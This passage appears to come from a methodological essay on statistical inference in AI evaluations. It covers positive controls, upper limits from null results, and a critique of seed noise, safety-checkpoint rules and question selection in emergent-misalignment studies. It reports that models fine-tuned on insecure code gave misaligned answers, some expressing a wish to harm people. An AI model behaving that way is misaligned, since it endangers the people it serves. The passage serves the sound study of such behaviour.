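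A narrow interval around zero can mislead too, if the measure does not respond to the effect. A *positive control*, in which researchers create the effect on purpose, can reveal this. Opoku and Banahene trained a model on leaked science questions with their answers. Compared with questions left out of training, its accuracy rose by 49 points on the original questions and by 51 on rewritten ones. Their audit measures the gap between original and rewritten questions, which was −2 points, with an interval from −11 to 7. The rewritten questions kept the answer options word for word, so a model that had memorised the answers did about equally well on both.

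Xu and colleagues state one of their null results as an upper limit. No self-trained model gave more than one correct answer in 128 samples on any problem that the untrained model never solved in 1,408. They conclude that self-training raised none of these problems above a success rate of about 2.4%, the rate their test would detect 80% of the time. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a problem with a true rate of 2.4% would give at most one success in 128 samples about 18% of the time. For a single problem, a 95% upper limit is closer to 3.7%.

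### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and some of its answers to unrelated questions expressed a wish to harm people. Any claim about it needs a control model fine-tuned on neutral data, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training.

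Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and a control copy on secure code, using two training seeds. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The table gives the control's average score minus the average score of the copy trained on insecure code, so a positive number means the insecure code made the model worse. The table omits one model with results for only one seed.

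| Model | First seed | Second seed | Average | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 3.74 | consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.12 | consistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1.82 | inconsistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1.53 | inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.67 | inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 | none |
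| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.23 | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | none |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 | none |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 | −0.37 | −0.02 | none |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.46 | −0.48 | −0.97 | none |

The published verdict is "consistent" if the difference was significant on both seeds and "inconsistent" if it was significant on only one. These tests compare completions from two finished models, so they do not account for noise from training runs.

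The gaps between seeds, pooled over the 11 models, give a rough estimate of that noise. A single-seed difference has a standard deviation of 0.53 points, which includes sampling noise. The average difference over two seeds has a standard error of 0.38 and must exceed about 0.8 to be significant. Both DeepSeek models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B pass this threshold. GPT-OSS-20B passes it in the opposite direction, with better scores after training on insecure code. Correcting for testing 11 models raises the threshold to about 1.3, which only the DeepSeek models and Llama-3.1-70B pass.

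Pooling assumes that all the models are equally noisy, which may overstate the noise for Qwen3-235B, whose two results are close together. But two seeds are too few to estimate each model's noise separately. The multiplier on the standard error would be 12.7, and not even DeepSeek-V3.1 would pass. With pooling, DeepSeek-V3.1's average is ten standard errors from zero, by far the strongest evidence for any of the open models.

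The results do not show that the effect came and went between seeds, although the label "inconsistent" suggests it did. The two seeds for DeepSeek-V3.1, which is labeled consistent, differ by more than the two seeds of any "inconsistent" model. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the first threshold, with a p-value of 0.051. A difference that is significant on one seed and just short of significance on the other is weak evidence that the seeds disagree.

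The verdict "none" has a similar weakness. With the pooled noise, the 95% interval for Qwen3-30B-Instruct runs from about −0.6 to 1.1, so it extends almost to the average effect in Qwen3-235B.

The sample sizes also need explaining. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the first seed's difference of 1.34 has a p-value of 0.205, which implies a standard error of about 1. With 720 completions from each model and scores between 0 and 10, the standard error could not exceed 0.27, so this comparison must have used far fewer completions. Schreiber and Goldstein say they excluded completions containing code, which may be the reason. If the two models wrote code in response to different prompts, the exclusion could also bias the difference.

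They then use null results as evidence of safety. To test whether stopping training early prevents misalignment, they find the latest checkpoint at which the treated model does not differ significantly from its control, and call it safe. By that checkpoint, models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding task. Under this rule, the final Llama-3.1-70B model from the first seed counts as safe with a difference of 0.99, while Qwen3-235B counts as misaligned with 1.02. Testing fewer prompts would make more checkpoints count as safe, and choosing the latest one favours checkpoints where noise hid a difference. The case is stronger for DeepSeek-V3.1, because on the first seed the measured difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. An equivalence test with a fixed margin would show which of the other checkpoints are close to their controls.

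### Eight questions with a hundred answers each

Early work on emergent misalignment relied heavily on eight questions with many answers to each. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated this test on GPT-4o with about 800 answers per model, slightly more than the 720 in their own test of 240 prompts. On a scale of 0 to 100, training on insecure code lowered alignment by 32 points on "What is your wish?", 30 points on a question about ruling the world, and between 2 and 13 points on each of the other six questions.

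The average of the eight differences is 12.9 points. Treating each question as one observation gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 23 points, or 77% either side of the average. The paper's interval for the standardised effect extends only about 8% either side, which is far too narrow for a claim about questions in general. More answers per question would hardly narrow the wider interval. The published effect size implies that single answers vary by about 15 points, so with a hundred answers per question, sampling contributes only about 3% of the variance between the eight differences.

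Even the wide interval assumes that the questions are a fair sample. The original researchers picked these eight because they had produced interesting behaviour, and no error bar computed from the eight can correct for that selection. On a set of 48 questions fixed in advance, the researchers found misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 20% on the eight. In the repeat by Schreiber and Goldstein, the effect was 11.7 points on the eight questions and 6.5 on the 48.

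A few questions, each sampled many times, can show that misbehaviour occurs. If a fine-tuned model differs from the control by 30 points on one unrelated question, with about a hundred answers from each model, the difference is far beyond sampling noise and is enough to establish that this model misbehaves outside its training task. Estimating how often it does so, or determining whether one model is worse than another, requires many questions.

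The 240 prompts are a clear improvement, but they are probably not independent questions. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote five to eight prompts for each of eight categories, had a language model produce variations, and kept 30 per category. Variations of one prompt are likely to produce similar differences, so it is safer to cluster by handwritten prompt. That leaves 40 to 64 clusters, close to the rule-of-thumb minimum of 50.
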